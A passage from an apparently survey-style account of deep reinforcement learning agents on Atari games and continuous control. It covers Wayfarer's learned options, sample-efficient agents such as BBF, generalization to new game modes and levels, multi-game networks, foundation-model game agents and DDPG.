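Planning helps an agent reach rewards that its model predicts, but a model trained on play without any rewards cannot learn to predict them. MuZero did worse than random play on *Skiing* and *Solaris*, where random play scores −17,098 and 1,236 respectively. More experience did not solve this. Kapturowski and colleagues put MuZero's median at 1,006% after 200 million frames and 2,041% after 20 billion. The latter is lower than the figure Badia and colleagues had taken from MuZero's 2019 preprint. The hundredfold increase in play raised the number of games on which MuZero beat the human tester only from 49 to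 51.

### Wayfarer: skills from the structure of experience

Agent57 still chooses one joystick action at a time. In October 2026 Lintunen and Machado introduced Wayfarer, which also learns options, which are skills that last for several steps. Each option has its own policy and a rule for when to stop, and the agent can select an option just as it selects a joystick action.

Wayfarer finds its options without using the score. One of its networks learns features of the screen that change as slowly as possible while the agent plays, but still differ from one another. If two rooms are joined by a narrow door, an agent that moves at random spends a long time in one room before it crosses, so the slowest feature might be near −1 in the left room and +1 in the right. Wayfarer trains one option to raise each feature and another to lower it. A move that takes the feature from −0.2 to 0.3 gives the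 first option a reward of 0.5 and the second −0.5. The first option takes the agent through the door to the right room, and the second takes it back to the left.

Some things on the screen change slowly whatever the agent does. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a road, the slowest feature at first followed the two slowest cars. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained the network to predict, from two screens, which action the agent took after the first one. The feature then followed the player's position.

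The agent chooses from ten options and 18 joystick actions, and learns the value of all 28 from the game's rewards. An option has a 20% probability of stopping at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. With options from the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent can reach the key in a few choices, compared with about 70 single actions. Two options that Wayfarer learned when it had seen only that room also worked in rooms it had never visited, where the player used ropes and ladders and avoided skulls. In *Private Eye*, after 6% of training, one option led the player to the gun, which takes about 600 correct single actions to reach.

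Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on the ten hard games Badia and colleagues had singled out, using 200 million frames, sticky actions and one set of hyperparameters. They compared it with DQN, Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains on imagined play. The table shows the median run for each agent.

| Game | Human tester | DQN | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
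|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 16,927 | 6,045 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| *Freeway* | 29.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | −86 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| *Pong* | 14.6 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 122 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −17,934 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
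| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 1,734 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| *Surround* | 6.5 | −9.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 31 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

Wayfarer's interquartile mean was 65% of the tester's level. It beat Rainbow and IQN overall and roughly matched DreamerV3, which collects data from several games at once while Wayfarer plays only one. The published scores for DQN, Rainbow and IQN came from easier conditions, with no sticky actions, fewer buttons and a signal for lost lives, so the comparison may understate Wayfarer's lead over them.

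On *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent's median run beat the human tester, but the mean of its five runs, 4,187, did not. On *Pitfall!* it learned options that cross the pits and water, but it never scored a point. It did worse than DQN on *Beam Rider* and worse than random play on *Skiing*, where its discount factor of 0.99, like DQN's, gives almost no weight to the result at the end of the race.

To measure what the options contribute, Lintunen and Machado trained a version without them. After 100 million frames, the full agent's median was 2.5 times that version's, and its mean was 1.2 times as high. Another version used options only to explore, without learning their values. It did about as well as the full agent on the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. These comparisons used three runs per game.

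MEME still beats the human tester on far more games. It did so on 54 of 57 in the same 200 million frames, so it missed at most three of these ten, while Wayfarer's median run missed five. But MEME builds on Agent57's many parallel actors and hand-designed family of 32 policies. Five of the ten games were also among those used to tune MEME.

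## How much experience do these agents need?

In the 2015 study, DQN trained for 50 million agent steps on each game, or 926 hours of play. The human tester had about two hours, so DQN had about 460 times as much practice.

After two hours of play, a DQN agent has barely begun training. It plays at random for the first 56 minutes without training. After 100,000 steps, or 111 minutes, it has made 12,500 training updates and still picks 95.5% of its actions at random.

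Gathering this much experience is quick in an emulator, which at 6,000 frames per second can produce 926 hours of play in just over nine hours. A robot cannot move a hundred times faster, and nobody can let an untrained agent make a clinic's decisions for years.

### The *Frostbite* objection

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) used the game *Frostbite* to criticize DQN in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. The player jumps between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, and must enter it before time runs out. After 926 hours of play, DQN had come only about 6% of the way from random play to the human tester's score. A person can grasp the aim within minutes, or by watching somebody else play, and can switch to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, without starting again. DQN's network stores the values of actions for one reward, so a new aim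 means new training. Lake and colleagues concluded that people learn a model of the game's objects and how they behave, while DQN learns something much narrower.

The usual reply is that the tester did not start from nothing. An adult has spent decades learning to see, to expect objects to keep moving and to recognise ladders, water and enemies, and has probably played other games. DQN starts with random weights and has to learn to see as well as to play in its 926 hours. The comparison therefore counts all of DQN's learning but only the tester's last two hours, so it cannot show that people have a better learning rule. Lake and colleagues could accept this, because they wanted researchers to build such knowledge into machines. The reply also doesn't help an engineer whose robot lacks that knowledge.

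### Two hours per game

Atari 100k gives an agent about as much practice time as the human tester had, with 100,000 agent steps on each of 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues introduced it with SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict the game's screens and practised on its own predictions. The table shows the IQM of human-normalised scores for SimPLe and later agents. The figures for SimPLe and SPR come from the 2022 paper on IRIS, a later agent that also learns a model, and most of the others come from Chen and colleagues.

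| Agent | Main idea | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Practice inside a learned simulator | 13% |
| Data-efficient Rainbow, DER (2019) | Rainbow with new settings, including more updates per step | 18% |
| DrQ (2020) | Small random changes to the training images | 28% |
| SPR (2021) | Predicting the network's own future representations | 34% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | MuZero's search, with a prediction task like SPR's | at least 100% |
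| BBF (2023) | A much larger network, trained harder | 104.5% |

In SPR (self-predictive representations), the network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called its representation. It learns to predict the representations of the next few screens from the current representation and the actions taken. Most transitions in a game carry no reward, and the network learns little from them through DQN updates early on. The prediction task lets it learn from every transition.

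EfficientZero was the first to reach the tester's level, but it needed a lot of computing. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) report in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that it takes 8.5 hours on 512 processor cores and four graphics processors. Their own agent, BBF, needs ten hours on one processor and half of one graphics processor. BBF descends directly from DQN through Rainbow and SPR, and it does not learn a simulator or plan ahead.

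### Why harder training can backfire

Raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per agent step, is the obvious way to learn more from two hours of play, but without other changes many agents gain nothing from a higher ratio or get worse. The ratio is 0.25 for DQN, 1 for DER and 2 for SPR.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to early data in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let an agent that controls a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on those alone, and then trained it normally. It never recovered, even after almost a million new transitions. In another test, an agent with nine updates per step learned badly. A fresh network with the same settings learned quickly from the data that agent had collected, so the data were good enough and the fault lay in the original network, which had trained on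 them from the start.

One cause is overfitting. With few transitions in memory, the network fits chance patterns in them, and its targets include its own mistaken estimates. The agent then acts on those estimates and gathers more data of the same kind. The other cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time adapts more and more slowly to new targets. Sokar and colleagues found in 2023 that many units in such networks become inactive. A rectifier unit that outputs zero for every screen receives no correction, so it stays inactive.

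Chen and colleagues found another symptom in the weights. They measured each layer's "spike ratio", its largest weight divided by the size that 99% of its weights stay below. When they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 4, the spike ratio grew, especially in the layers after the convolutions, as a few weights became much larger while the rest hardly changed.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset the last layers to random values at intervals but keep the replay memory, since experience is the scarce resource. A fresh layer can relearn from the whole memory within a few thousand updates, without the bias towards the first hour of experience. D'Oro and colleagues (2023) also moved the convolutional layers part of the way towards random values. With both kinds of reset, their agent SR-SPR kept improving up to a replay ratio of 16, which is 64 times DQN's.

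### How BBF works

BBF starts from SR-SPR and replaces DQN's three convolutional layers with a 15-layer network whose layers are four times their usual width. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's network in the same way without the other changes, its performance collapsed. The larger network helps only in combination with the following changes.

- **Replay ratio.** BBF makes eight updates per agent step. With minibatches of 32, it trains on each transition about 256 times on average, against DQN's eight.
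- **Resets.** Every 40,000 updates, or less than six minutes of play, BBF gives its last layers new random weights and moves the convolutional layers halfway to random values. SR-SPR moved them only 20% of the way. A weight of 0.8 with a random target of 0.2 becomes 0.5 in BBF and 0.68 in SR-SPR.
- **Changing targets.** Just after a reset, each target adds up ten real rewards and uses a discount factor of 0.97. Over the next 10,000 updates these shift to three rewards and 0.997.
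- **Weight decay.** The optimiser steadily shrinks the weights, which limits overfitting and helps more at high replay ratios.

Changing the targets during training resolves the trade-off in multi-step returns, because long returns suit a network that has just lost its estimates and short ones are more accurate in the end. The discount factor also rises, from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at 0.97 and 74% at 0.997, so the agent learns about the near future before the distant one.

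Schwarzer and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, with 15 runs per game. Performance dropped substantially without the resets or without SPR's prediction task. The target network was also critical when the network was large, although DrQ and SPR did not use one. Rainbow's noisy layers made no significant difference, and removing them cut the computation for each pass through the network by a factor of 2.5.

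To check whether BBF had merely adapted to the 26 benchmark games, Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on the other 29, with sticky actions. These games were harder for every agent, but on both sets BBF after two hours roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data. BBF's components helped even more on the unseen games. The researchers also trained a version that needs less compute, with two updates per step, for a million agent steps. SPR and SR-SPR levelled off, while BBF reached the score that Rainbow gets after 20 million.

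### Five networks instead of one

BBF's success raised the question of whether an even larger network would do better. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) compared two ways to use about five times as many weights. One made BBF's layers five times wider, and the other, MeanQ-BBF, trained five separate copies of BBF and averaged their Q-values, both to choose actions and to compute targets. If the errors of the five estimates were independent, their average would vary 2.2 times less than a single estimate. Each copy has its own replay memory, sampling priorities and prediction task to keep the errors as independent as possible. The average is steady enough that MeanQ-BBF omits the target network and double Q-learning.

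| Agent | Weights | IQM | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84% | 1 |
| Wider BBF | 210 million | 72% | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 96% | 8.1 |

Computing time is given in GPU-hours relative to BBF. It rises faster than the number of copies because computing the targets for each of the five copies uses estimates from all five, so an update takes 25 evaluations instead of one. All three agents used a replay ratio of 2 to save computing time, so BBF's 84% is lower than its published 104.5% at a ratio of 8.

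The gain is moderate. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games but fell from 342 points to 187 on *Breakout*, and there were only five runs per game. It also needs a lot of computing for that gain. Raising BBF's replay ratio from two updates per step to eight takes about four times as much computing and adds 20 points, if the two papers' figures are comparable, while the ensemble takes eight times as much and adds 12. The ensemble makes sense mainly where experience is so scarce that the amount of computing hardly matters. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect it to benefit from a higher replay ratio too, but did not test this.

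### Value-based agents and learned models in 2026

Agents that learn a model of the game and practise inside it, as SimPLe did, have meanwhile caught up with BBF at 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Approach | IQM | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Learned model | 49.0% | 9 |
| EASimulus | Learned model | 100.4% | 12 |
| BBF | Value-based | 104.5% | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | Value-based | 107.0% | 14 |
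| ITC | Learned model | 109.2% | not stated |

The top four agents are too close to rank. EASimulus and ITC both build on an earlier agent, Simulus, which scored 99.0% in the ITC paper and 91.3% in a rerun for the EASimulus paper. That difference is almost as large as the whole spread from EASimulus to ITC.

Two papers improve the world model's predictions. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common fault of such models, in which objects double or vanish as the predictions run on. The model divides each screen into patches and predicts the next screen patch by patch, so nothing stops it from drawing one enemy in two places. Identifiable Token Correspondence (ITC) matches the patches of the new screen to those of the old one. Each new patch is either copied from an old patch, which can be used only once, or generated afresh. *From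 Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind EASimulus to predict which parts of the screen are about to change, as well as the screen itself. This raised the *Breakout* score from 153 to 237.

Chen and colleagues' agent averages several networks, as MeanQ-BBF does, and resets a layer when its spike ratio gets too high. After a rewarded action, it also prevents the target from using the same action again, to break the loop in which a reward keeps inflating that action's estimated value. It scores higher than BBF on the IQM but lower on the mean, 180% against 225%.

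In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suspect that learning a model helps because predicting gives the network a better representation, and that planning or imagined practice adds little. They prove that, for linear value estimates, learning the values directly leads to the same solution as computing them from a learned linear model, and that the error in those values is bounded by the model's errors in predicting rewards and next states. Their agent, MR.Q, therefore learns features that predict rewards and what happens next, then trains ordinary Q-values on them. BBF and EfficientZero fit this view, since both rely on nearly the same prediction task but only EfficientZero plans.

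MR.Q is weaker on Atari 100k. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, measured an IQM of 41% for MR.Q, 42% for their own agent, which predicts the next screen, and 54% for DreamerV3. All three are meant to handle both robots and games with one method, and they score far below agents that specialise in Atari.

With more experience, the model-based agent keeps its lead over a general value-based agent. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026) trained ULD, an agent very similar to MR.Q, for 2.5 million agent steps per game, or 46 hours of play, in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*.

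| Agent | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17% | 12% |
| Rainbow | 61% | 40% |
| ULD | 90% | 96% |
| DreamerV3 | 146% | 125% |

In the per-game scores, the *Defender* entries for DQN and Rainbow repeat ULD's score on *Crazy Climber*, which must be a copying error. An error in one game barely changes an IQM, and this one does not affect the gap between ULD and DreamerV3. The omission of BBF is a larger limitation. BBF scored twice as much as DreamerV3 at 100,000 steps, but rankings at one budget are a poor guide to rankings at another, so these figures don't show which approach is better at 46 hours.

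### Where two hours is not enough

An agent can have an IQM of 100% and still fail on many games. On 11 of the 26 games, no agent in the per-game results of Feigenbaum and colleagues or Peng and colleagues reached the tester's score. The table gives human-normalised scores after two hours of play, with BBF and MeanQ-BBF at a replay ratio of 2.

| Game | BBF | MeanQ-BBF | EASimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
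| *Chopper Command* | 43% | 77% | 40% |
| *Battle Zone* | 48% | 67% | 34% |
| *Frostbite* | 55% | 44% | 12% |
| *Asterix* | 34% | 32% | 17% |
| *Q\*bert* | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 26% | 25% | 17% |
| *Hero* | 22% | 15% | 21% |
| *Amidar* | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| *Alien* | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| *Seaquest* | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| *Private Eye* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These failures don't show in the average because the agents score several times the tester's level on games such as *Boxing*, *Breakout* and *Krull*, where quick reactions earn points within seconds. *Private Eye* requires a long search before the first large reward, and in *Seaquest* the tester scored 42,000 points by surviving much longer than any of these agents can.

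More play helps on some of the 11 games. After 46 hours, DreamerV3 scored above the tester on *Chopper Command*, *Frostbite* and *Q\*bert*, and ULD did so on *Frostbite*. On *Frostbite*, the game that Lake and colleagues chose, the best agents have gone from 6% of the tester's level after 926 hours to more than 100% after 46. But 46 hours is still about 23 times the tester's practice, and DreamerV3's *Frostbite* result is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2,151 to 8,291 points that includes the tester's 4,335.

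## Does an agent trained on one game play another?

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues tested each of their 49 DQN networks only on the game it had trained on. Some could not have played certain other games, because a network with four outputs cannot choose among 18 actions.

An agent can be general in three ways. A general recipe is a learning algorithm whose settings work on many tasks, with a new network for each. A shared network performs many tasks with one set of weights, after training on all of them. A transferable policy works on tasks it never trained on. DQN demonstrated only a general recipe. As *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* puts it, "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and groups DQN with AlphaZero and DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns more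 than 150 tasks with one configuration, but trains a separate network for each.

### *Breakout* with the paddle moved

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, the actor-critic method with parallel players, on standard *Breakout* and tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick of a certain colour. It plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Moving a wall doesn't change the rules it has learned, so it can use them to make a new plan.

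| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object positions | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues trained A3C for only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of a normal Atari run, and did not report its score on the standard layout, so it may have played the original game badly too. The Schema Network also had an advantage because it received a list of objects instead of pixels.

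A further experiment avoids the first problem, because both systems trained until their scores stopped improving. In training, bricks of six colours added a point, bricks of two colours subtracted one, and all were placed at random. In the test, the bricks that added points were all on one side and the others on the opposite side, so a player that had learned the colours would aim for the first side. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.8 when given only the image and 1.6 when also given object positions.

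### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes and difficulty levels. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, with sticky actions and five runs per game, then measured its average score over 100 episodes in nine other modes.

They also tried two standard remedies for overfitting. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. The rates were 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the next layer. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. The table shows five of the nine modes.

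| New mode | Default-trained DQN | The same with regularisation | DQN trained from scratch in the new mode | Regularised DQN after 50 million more frames in the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| *Freeway*, buses and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| *Hero*, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| *Breakout*, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 96 |
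| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |

A DQN agent trained on the default mode of *Freeway* scored 31.4 in that mode but only 15.8 when some of the cars changed speed, although going up and avoiding cars should still work. With buses and faster traffic it scored 0.2, less than the 5.0 scored by repeating a single action throughout. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent at intervals during training. In two of the three new modes, its score rose and then fell as training in the default mode continued, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

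Regularisation helped little when the agent played a new mode without further training. Training from scratch was still better in seven of the nine cases. Regularisation helped more when the agent kept learning in the new mode. After 50 million frames there, a network that started with the regularised weights beat one that started with random weights in eight of the nine. Without regularisation, pretraining could lower the score. In *Hero*, the pretrained network reached only 497 points, against 1,425 for one trained from scratch.

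That comparison leaves out the pretrained network's 50 million frames of training in the default mode. Compared with a network trained for 100 million frames in the new mode, the pretrained network did better in six of the nine, sometimes by less than the variation between runs. The benefit of reuse is clearer when there are several new modes, because one pretraining run serves them all.

### Lower scores on easier games

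A lower score in a new mode may only mean that the mode is harder, as it probably is when *Hero* starts at level 5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* deals with this by making the games easier, editing the console's memory while a game runs, for example to stop every car in *Freeway*. The researchers tested agents trained for 200 million frames, including DQN, C51 and PPO, on about 30 variants of 17 games, and every agent's overall score dropped. They also gave 128 people 10 to 15 minutes of practice on a game, then tested each person on the original and on a variant. People adapted far better than the agents.

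In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball, and agents learned to use the paddle's height as a guide to the ball's height. When the researchers kept the opponent still after each of its returns, the game became easier for a person, but the agents could no longer rely on this shortcut. Their play in the original game doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a larger network, did worse on the variants but still averaged above the human reference.

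An agent can depend on the details of its training setup even when the game stays the same. The *Physical Atari* agents, for example, scored lower when their developers moved them to a second robot of the same design.

### How many levels are enough?

If agents overfit because their training has too little variety, more variety should help. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 games with an almost unlimited number of program-generated levels. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels.

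Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for harder ones.

Another experiment imitated the Atari setup by running every episode through the same sequence of levels. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but they became competent at the first several. When the levels then came in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. An Atari score cannot show whether an agent has learned skills that transfer or only how to play one sequence of levels, because the agent is trained and tested on the same sequence.

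Variety also makes learning harder. The three-layer network from the 2015 DQN almost completely failed to train on Procgen, while larger networks scored higher on both the training levels and new ones. Rainbow learned nothing useful until Cobbe and colleagues averaged its updates over eight parallel workers, and even then it was less consistent than PPO.

The benefit of variety extends to Q-learning. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), the performance gap between old and new tasks shrank towards zero as the training tasks became more diverse, both for PPO and for PQN, the Q-learning method that needs neither replay nor a target network. In a second test, on continuous control, the gap only halved, from about −0.95 with the least diversity to −0.5 with a thousand times as much. All these tests used new versions of a familiar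 task, which differ from the training tasks much less than a new game would.

### One network for many games

A simple way to get one network that plays several games is to train a separate player for each game and then combine them. *Policy Distillation* (2015) trained a DQN for each game, froze it, and used its play as training data for a single student network. With ten games, the student had four times as many weights as one DQN. The student's training is supervised, so it avoids the instability of training towards moving targets. The method doesn't reduce the experience needed, because every game still needs its own DQN.

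Training one network on all the games at once lets games with large or frequent rewards dominate the updates. Pop-Art's rescaling reduced this problem enough for one agent to learn all 57 games. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded play and predicts actions instead of values. It receives the recent screens and actions and a desired return, and predicts what a player with that return would do next. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one such network to play up to 46 games at close to human level.

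A network that predicts recorded actions has trouble outperforming the players it learned from. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (Kumar et al., 2022) returned to Q-learning, which can combine good stretches from different mediocre playthroughs. Its network had up to 80 million weights, shared across 40 games except for a separate output layer for each.

Learning from recordings has its own danger. If the network overvalues an action that the recordings seldom contain, it never plays the action and so never finds out. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

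0.05 × ( log of the sum of exp Q(s, a′) over all actions − Q(s, a) )

Here a is the recorded action. With Q-values of 9.2, 9.5, 8.9 and 9.0, the bracket is 1.06 if the recorded action is the second and 1.66 if it is the third. Training lowers the values of actions in general and raises the value of the recorded action.

The recordings came from DQN's own training runs. Trained on only the first fifth of each run, in which DQN's play had an IQM of 51%, the network reached 77.8%, compared with 30.6% for the Decision Transformer. With the complete runs, the network reached 114.1% and the Decision Transformer 111.8%. Changing the loss to predict a distribution of returns, as C51 does, raised the largest network's median from 59.5% to 98.9%, perhaps because the range of Q-values differs so much between games. The main results come from one training run per network, so only the large differences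 are reliable.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether this pretraining helped on five games the network had not seen. They kept the layers that process the image, gave the later layers new random weights, and trained on 1% of each game's recordings, or about nine hours of play. The pretrained network scored 45% higher on average than the same network trained from scratch. They also tested it on three of the modes that Farebrother and colleagues had used, where after 3 million frames of play it beat a DQN that had trained on the same modes for 50 million.

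These gains come from reusing the layers that process the image, since the layers that choose actions had to be trained from scratch. Pretraining did not help much when the network had to learn *Space Invaders*, a game it had not seen, by playing it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is exploration. An agent that learns by playing has to discover how to score, whereas recordings already contain examples.

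Games can also interfere with one another inside a shared network. *MHWA* (2026) reduces this interference by sending each input to two of four specialised subnetworks. It reached an interquartile mean of 88% on 14 games, against 53% for a similar-sized network without them. Its input includes a label for the game, so it does not have to identify the game itself.

### Starting from what people know

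Models trained on text and images have some of the knowledge that people bring to a new game. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to play seven hard Atari games without any training on them. GPT-4o received four screens and the list of actions, and had to infer the aim of each game.

It often did. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it identified the key as the goal, but it could not time its jumps and scored 0. In *Gravitar* it scored 500, more than Rainbow after 2.5 million steps. Sasso and colleagues also count *Freeway* and *Solaris* as successes, which is generous. The agent scored 21 in *Freeway*, less than the 23 that Farebrother and colleagues measured for repeating one action, and 600 in *Solaris*, about half the score of random play.

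Current models are far stronger but still slow. Luo and colleagues report a 2026 test on 60 tasks in six types of game, in which GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response. When the games paused while it responded, it beat a faster model in five of the six types. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, against 13.5 for the faster model. Scores from paused games, such as the web games in *Game-TARS* (2025), are therefore a better measure of a model's judgement than of its ability to play in real time.

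Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) combines a general model with training in fast control. The researchers started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini, and trained it on recordings of people playing 3D games with instructions such as "gather wood". The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, only in the training games.

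SIMA 2 was then tested on two games outside its training. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1, an earlier agent without Gemini, managed two. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, it carried out instructions that SIMA 1 could not. Even experienced players of other games who were new to these two succeeded on only about 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of the *ASKA* tasks at their first attempt.

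SIMA 2 seems to need both sources of human knowledge, the gameplay training and Gemini's general knowledge. Without the gameplay training, Gemini succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 1, which had the gameplay training but not Gemini's general knowledge, could not recognise a campfire in *ASKA*'s unfamiliar style. The new games were partly familiar, however, because *ASKA* has the same gathering, crafting and fighting as the training games, and *Minecraft* is widely covered on the internet. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) note in *From Atari to EVE Online* that SIMA 2 follows instructions instead of maximising a score, so its results cannot be compared directly with Atari scores.

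Pretraining on other games saves only part of the work of learning a new one. *NitroGen* (2026) held one game out of pretraining, then trained the agent on a limited amount of play from that game. In a game viewed from above, the pretrained agent completed 10% more tasks than one trained from scratch, and in a 3D role-playing game it completed 25% more. The largest gain, 52%, came on one type of task with 30 hours of data.

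Reinforcement learning can still greatly improve a pretrained model. In *Player-1* (2026), a model trained on recorded play completed 10.5% of 300 *Minecraft* tasks, and 38.3% after reinforcement learning in sixteen artificial game worlds. The model also played *Watch Dogs 2*, a commercial game absent from both stages of training, without further learning.

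## Does the recipe work for simulated robots and continuous control?

An Atari player chooses among at most 18 joystick actions. A robot's motors can apply any force within their range, so each of its actions is a list of real numbers, one per motor. Researchers call such tasks continuous control and usually study them in physics simulators such as MuJoCo, where simple robots walk, hop and reach for objects.

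DQN cannot handle these tasks directly. It needs the highest Q-value in a state both to choose an action and to compute each training target, and it finds that value by comparing its outputs, one per action. A network cannot have an output for every real-valued action, so the program would have to search numerically for the best action at every decision, and again for each of the 32 transitions in a minibatch.

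An obvious way to apply DQN to continuous control is to allow only a few settings per motor. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) calculated how many actions this would create for an arm with seven joints, like a human's. With three settings per joint (full force one way, none, and full force the other way), there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. DQN needs 513 output weights per action, so its last layer would grow to 1.1 million weights. With 21 settings per joint, there are 21⁷ combinations, or about 1.8 billion, far more than an agent could try. Giving each combination its own output also ignores the fact that neighbouring settings have similar effects.

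### DDPG: a second network that supplies the best action

Lillicrap and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, kept DQN's replay memory and target network but trained a second network to propose the best action. They called the algorithm deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. Its actor, μ(s), outputs one number per motor. Its critic, Q(s, a), takes the state and an action together and returns a single Q-value, as NFQ's network had done. One value per run is enough here, because DDPG only ever needs the value of one proposed action. The algorithm repeats these steps:

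1. The actor proposes an action, the program adds random noise to it, and the simulator carries it out.
2. The program stores the transition in a replay memory that can hold a million.
3. It draws a minibatch and computes a target for each transition, y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor.
4. It moves the critic's estimates towards these targets, as in DQN.
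5. It changes the actor's weights so that the critic's estimate for the actor's own actions rises.
6. It moves both copies a small part of the way towards the current networks: θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ = 0.001.

Step 5 replaces the search for a maximum. Suppose that for one motor, in some state, the critic's estimate is 10 − (a − 0.6)², where a is the force. If the actor outputs 0.2, the estimate is 9.84 and its slope is 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8. Because the slope is positive, a slightly larger force would raise the estimate, so the program adjusts the actor's weights to increase its output. With seven motors, one backward pass through the critic gives all seven slopes. Because the method follows the slope uphill, it may settle on a nearby peak when a higher one exists elsewhere.

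The copies in step 6 change gradually, while DQN's target network changes in jumps. With τ = 0.001, the copies close half of any gap to the current networks in about 700 updates. The noise in step 1 also suits physical tasks because successive values are similar. Limbs have momentum, so unrelated pushes would mostly cancel out.

Unlike pixels, joint states mix positions and velocities, which have different units and ranges. Lillicrap and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales each number across a minibatch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the same settings could work for every robot despite these differences.

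### What DDPG achieved

Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on 26 physics tasks and a car-racing game, with five runs each. Training lasted at most 2.5 million steps, a twentieth of DQN's 50 million. The agent received either joint states or 64 × 64 pixel camera images. In the image version, the simulator held each action for three steps and the network received the three resulting colour images, much like DQN's frame stack.

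The table gives average scores for six tasks and the median over all 26, on a scale where random actions get 0 and a planning program gets 1. The planner used the simulator's own equations to look 0.25 to 0.6 seconds ahead. The last column is for an agent that received joint states and had no target networks.

| Task | Joint states | Pixels | No target networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
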